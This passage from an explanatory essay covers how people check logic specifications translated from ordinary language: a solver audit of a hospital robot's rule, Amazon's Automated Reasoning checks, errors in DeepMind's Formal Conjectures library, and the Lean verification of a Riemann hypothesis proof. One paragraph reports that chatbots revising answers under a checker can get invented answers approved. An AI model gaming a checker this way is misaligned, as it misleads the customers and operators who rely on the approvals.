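The result does not contradict the capture-the-flag studies, because the participants had different tasks. PolicySummarizer's users had to report what a policy allows, which the tool displayed almost directly, but not decide whether the policy was what its owner wanted. The capture-the-flag players had to work out both what a rule allowed and whether any of it could lose the game. A good summary shows people what a rule allows, so they can concentrate on judging whether any of it is a problem.

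### Four ways to audit the robot's rule

The hospital's ward manager could read the formula, judge example trips, use a solver to find out what the rule permits, or compare the rule with another version.

A person checking the rule □(steady red → ¬enter) has to notice that it leaves out flashing lights. She may know that flashing lights mean stop and still read "steady red" as "red". Asking her whether the rule is correct also encourages her to approve it. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several rules and asking which is valid, but they have not tested this.

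People can judge example trips without reading the formula, but 5,000 ordinary trips would not include a flashing light, so someone has to choose the examples well. Roy and Huang, for instance, use traces on which two candidate formulas disagree. People also mislabel examples. *Policy by Example* (2017) describes a system that learns security policies from examples that users label. It reports that after eight participants had reviewed their own labels by hand, the system helped each of them find at least as many further errors as the manual review had found.

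With a solver, the manager can ask a question that doesn't mention flashing lights: "Can the robot ever enter when the light isn't green?" Suppose the model gives the light four possible states: green, steady red, flashing red and dead. With ◇ for "at some moment", the solver looks for a trace that satisfies

□(steady red → ¬enter) ∧ ◇(enter ∧ ¬green).

1. The solver might first return a trace in which the robot enters under a dead bulb. The manager confirms that the hospital allows this.
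2. An engineer excludes dead bulbs and runs the search again. The solver now returns a trace in which the robot enters under a flashing red light. The manager objects, and they have found the gap.
3. The engineer changes "steady red" to "any red" and repeats the search, still excluding dead bulbs. The solver reports that no such trace exists. The new rule therefore permits entry only under a green light or a dead bulb.

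The last answer covers every trace in the model, which no number of example trips could do. To reach it, the manager judged two concrete situations. The method can fail if the model has no separate state for flashing red. If the software records a flashing light as "other", the solver will return a trace with "other", and the manager can ask what that means. If it records the light as green, this search cannot reveal the problem.

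Once people trust a rule, it is useful to compare new versions with it. The solver can search for a trace that the old rule accepts and the new one rejects, and then for the reverse. After the correction, the first search finds a trace with entry under a flashing light and the second finds nothing, so the new rule is strictly tighter. If the hospital infers its rule again every month, the manager needs to review only the differences, but these won't reveal a gap that both versions share. Acar and Goldweber's entailment graph relies on similar comparisons made by a language model.

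### Experts with time, tools and knowledge of the domain

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions under which a hospital would approve a safety rule. The capture-the-flag players were new to the game, had one session, and risked only a small bonus. Only 13 players in the first study and 7 in the second rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Greenman's participants answered questions about abstract formulas without a solver. The users of PolicySummarizer had a tool but worked with policies that were not their own.

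An expert who has worked with a robot for years might do much better. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research on computer scientists in which years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than type of training did. Tools may also help experts. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a program that displays example behaviours for an STL formula, so that its writer can see where the formula differs from what they meant. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful for correcting their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations, but they were reporting their own experience and not the results of a controlled comparison.

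Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, and using software to show reviewers traces that only just satisfy a rule. For the hospital, knowing the ward may matter more than knowing logic, since a nurse who has moved infectious patients knows about flashing lights and a logician may not.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues warn that a verifier won't reveal a mistaken formula if the system has the same mistake. Even experienced engineers at the hospital will notice the flashing light only if they also ask what the rule permits.

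## Evidence from systems and libraries in use

Some organisations already rely on specifications translated from ordinary language, and a few have published how often the translations were wrong. Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a company's written policy into logic and tests a chatbot's answers against it. An airline could use it to catch its chatbot promising refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the service works and reports several tests of it.

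### A park's admission fee in logic

Their example is a park that charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40 per cent discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits in lots of five, at 60 cents each, and use each one as a dollar to pay up to half of the fee. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough.

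The service checks this answer in three steps:

1. In advance, a language model reads the policy in sections. For each section it writes variables, such as "it is the low season", and rules, such as "in the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". The software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules into a policy model, which is a learned specification. People at the company can then inspect, test and correct it.
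2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise (a senior has $35.40 in the low season) and a conclusion (the senior cannot enter). Under the default setting, all three translations must agree in meaning, or the service reports an ambiguity.
3. A solver works out whether the conclusion follows from the premise and the policy model. If it does, the service approves the answer as "valid". If the rules leave the matter open, the solver produces one case in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false.

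In this example, the solver finds a way for the senior to afford admission. Without credits, the senior would pay $35.75 after tax, 35 cents over budget. Using 15 credits reduces the discount and raises the fee to about $38.13 before tax, but the senior pays only $9 for credits worth $15. This brings the total to about $32.13 before tax and $35.34 after it. The chatbot's answer was wrong, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted it when the researchers asked them to check it.

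The solver's result depends on what "the final expense" means. The policy model applies tax to what the visitor spends. If the park instead taxes the whole fee, including the part paid in credits, the total is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver cannot determine which meaning the park intended, so someone at the park has to decide.

### What the 99 per cent counts

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about written policies. Of the answers, 377 were correct and 186 were bad. The researchers had made most of the bad answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or changing a "yes" to a "no". Nobody had reviewed the policy models. The researchers ran each case three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and compared the service with language models that judged the answers directly from the policy text.

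| Method | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations agree | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 5.6% |
| Service, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 7.8% |
| Model judge, three verdicts agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 7.6% |
| Model judge, one verdict | 35 (6.3%) | 400 (35.4%) | 8.0% |

Amazon advertises a "soundness" above 99 per cent, meaning that false approvals make up less than 1 per cent of all decisions. There were 10 in 1,689, or 0.6 per cent. An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a request is to end in a false approval. But a service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. A rival system called LINC scored 99.9 per cent while approving only 75 good answers and failing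 to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases. The researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall, the share of good answers approved.

The last column of the table is the relevant one for a customer who has received an approved answer. Of the 179 answers that the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18. A third of the answers in this test were bad, and the rate would be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes. If only 5 per cent were bad and the service handled them equally well, about 0.6 per cent of its approvals would be wrong, compared with 0.9 per cent for the strict judge. The service would also withhold approval from 857 of every 1,000 answers, of which 808 would be correct.

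With a single translation, the service's approvals were about as reliable as those of a single model judge, so the logic on its own seems to have made little difference. Requiring agreement helped the service more than it helped the judge, possibly because the solver compares the translations by meaning and detects small differences that three yes-or-no verdicts would hide. However, the strict service also approved less than half as many good answers as the strict judge, and the published comparison does not rule out that an even stricter judge would have done as well. The numbers are also small. Each case ran three times, so the 10 false approvals could come from as few as four different answers.

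Withholding approval does less harm if the chatbot can improve its answer. The service returns the solver's two cases as feedback, so the chatbot in the park example could add "unless you buy credits". With human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent.

Repeated revision also gives a chatbot more chances to produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts, much as training leads a robot to the gaps in its rule. An and colleagues' data include a small test of this, with 14 questions that could not be answered from the source text, so any approval was a mistake. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service had approved an answer to one question, the strict model judge to nine, and three less strict methods to all 14. A plausible invented answer seems less likely to pass a system that requires a derivation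 from the rules, though 14 questions are too few to estimate a rate.

### Reviewing an airline's refund policy

An and colleagues also used Ryanair's refund policy to measure what human review adds. They wrote 62 tests, some with statements copied from the policy and others with questions and answers from a language model or from three people. They compared the automatic policy model with a version that people had spent several hours correcting.

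| Policy model | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 2 of 18 | 11 of 44 (25%) | 96.8% |
| Reviewed | 0 of 18 | 20 of 44 (45.5%) | 100% |

The solver helped the reviewers find mistakes. The airline's policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to let board. The language model had translated both passages without connecting them, so one rule granted such a passenger a refund and another denied it. When a test included this situation, the solver reported that the situation was impossible under the policy model and identified the two conflicting rules.

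Other problems lay in the policy itself, and only the airline can resolve them. The policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but does not make clear whether a passenger who waited and then flew can still claim one. It is also vague about a death on the day of travel instead of before it.

The perfect score after review is weak evidence of a low error rate. With zero errors in 18 bad answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The reviewers had also run many of the tests while making their corrections and had held out only about a third. If the held-out tests had the same mix as the rest, they included about six bad answers, and zero errors in six would allow a rate of up to 39 per cent. The improvement on good answers is based on more cases, but the reviewers had seen many of those too.

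Amazon has since automated part of this work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), an announcement from June, describes two tools. One changes a policy model until it passes tests the customer wrote. The other rewrites variable descriptions so that translations disagree less often. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

A customer who uses the first tool should hold some tests back, because passing the tests that shaped a rule is poor evidence that the rule is right. With the tool for ambiguity, the risk is that rewriting a description changes its meaning. When Hall and Eiers had a model rewrite dialysis requirements until all the translations agreed, one requirement lost an option that the original had included. Fewer disagreements are an improvement only if the company checks that the new description matches what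 the company intended.

A policy model can also lack a variable that matters. AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may approve the statement. The hospital's rule has the same kind of gap, since it has no term for a flashing light. The service produces a report that links each rule to sentences in the source document and scores how well the rules cover the document. The report can reveal a sentence that the translator skipped, but not a case that the document never mentions.

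The service returns its findings but does not block answers, so even a correct verdict protects customers only if the company has programmed its chatbot to act on it.

Amazon built the service and ran these evaluations. It has not published its extended set of test questions, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment exactly. An and colleagues add that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make in practice.

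### Wrong statements in a library of conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public library led by Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Each statement is a specification, and a proof counts as a solution if Lean accepts it as proving that statement. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand and now mostly use AI tools. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution, yet the project has had to fix 291 statements that did not match what their contributors intended.

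| Cause of the error | Statements fixed |
|---|---|
| The translator misstated the source, for example by leaving out a condition | 140 |
| The translator overlooked how Lean defines something | 103 |
| The translator overlooked how Lean reads the notation, such as brackets | 9 |
| The source left out a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| The statement changed as people copied it, often through a typo | 15 |
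| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

The translators caused 252 of these errors. The other 39, or 13 per cent, came from the source text, so a perfectly faithful translation would have contained them too.

One faulty definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above the polynomial's highest power are zero, which is even. The formula "every coefficient is odd" therefore excluded every polynomial. The corrected version applies only to coefficients up to the highest power.

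An attempted proof can expose such a mistake. Under the faulty definition, no polynomial has only odd coefficients, so any claim about all such polynomials is true and any claim that one exists is false. An automated prover could settle either kind of claim in a few lines. DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the library, trying both to prove and to disprove the statements. People then inspect the results and mostly find wrong statements. Contributors also add tests, which are small facts that should hold, and the library now has 2,144 of them. A test that 3x² + 5x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have failed immediately under the faulty definition.

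The corrections sometimes reach the original source. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether certain polynomials of degree k take infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to write this problem in Lean showed that the published version needed extra conditions, including that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two. The website that catalogues Erdős's problems now includes these conditions.

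A quick proof is suspicious only because people already know that the problem should be hard. The hospital could run a similar check by giving the verifier a robot known to be unsafe. If that robot passed, the rule would clearly be too weak. But the learned rule about steady red lights would reject a robot that ignores all lights, so the test would expose the gap only if somebody thought to try a robot that stops at steady red lights and ignores flashing ones.

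Attempts at proof also tend to miss errors that leave a problem about as hard as before. An audit of 100 statements from a frozen early version of the library found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four could not be proved as stated, and three were weaker than intended, so Lean could accept a proof that did not prove the real theorem. The 291 fixes amount to less than 4 per cent of the library, so the audit suggests that review and proof attempts had missed many errors when the project froze that version.

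### Seventeen million lines and one short statement

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

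They could do this so quickly because the statement is short, even though the proof is long. The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formal version takes one line in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, though it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

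Loeffler and Stoll, who did not write the proof, had published the statement 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). This meets De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 condition that a program and its specification should be derived separately. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used its definitions to prove a well-known theorem about prime numbers in arithmetic progressions, which gave it a good chance to find any errors in them.

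The reviewers followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

**Is the statement right?** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But in Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Experts in Lean and in number theory carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

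**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled all 175,187 files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.

A proof's author could redefine a symbol so that a theorem looks right but means something else. The reviewers therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the theorem's statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. According to Lean's package directory, one of them, Comparator, takes a trusted file with the statement, another person's file with the proof, and a list of the axioms the proof may use. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out a change to the definitions the statement relies on.

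Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, accepted a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Lean has had a bug that undermined this kind of check, so the reviewers also used kernels that other people had written in other programming languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of these checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without an error, and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two further checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

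Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, or understand how the proof works. There is very little doubt about the specification, because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis means and many of them can read the formal version. The hypothesis is about numbers, so it doesn't depend on a sensor or a model of a building that could be wrong.

The statements in *Formal Conjectures* have served the same purpose for other results. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the library. When OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, its formal proof also used the library's statement, changing only things like notation and imports.

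Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Buzzard's Xena post, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. These include all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Mathlib does not yet define most of these groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the new definitions carefully. He considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

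Here a proof supports confidence in its specification, which reverses the usual order. Suppose the theorem states only that every finite simple group is on the list. If a mistaken definition left a sporadic group off the list, the theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. But a mistake that added something extra to the list would make the theorem weaker, and the proof would still succeed. The proof is therefore good evidence against definitions that make the theorem too strong, but little evidence against those that make it too weak.

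Readers can also be wrong about which theorem a proof establishes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

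A company's policy is more like the classification than the Riemann hypothesis. An and colleagues' translator produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. Someone who knows the business has to compare these with what the company wants, and there is no difficult theorem built on them whose proof would reveal a wrong rule.
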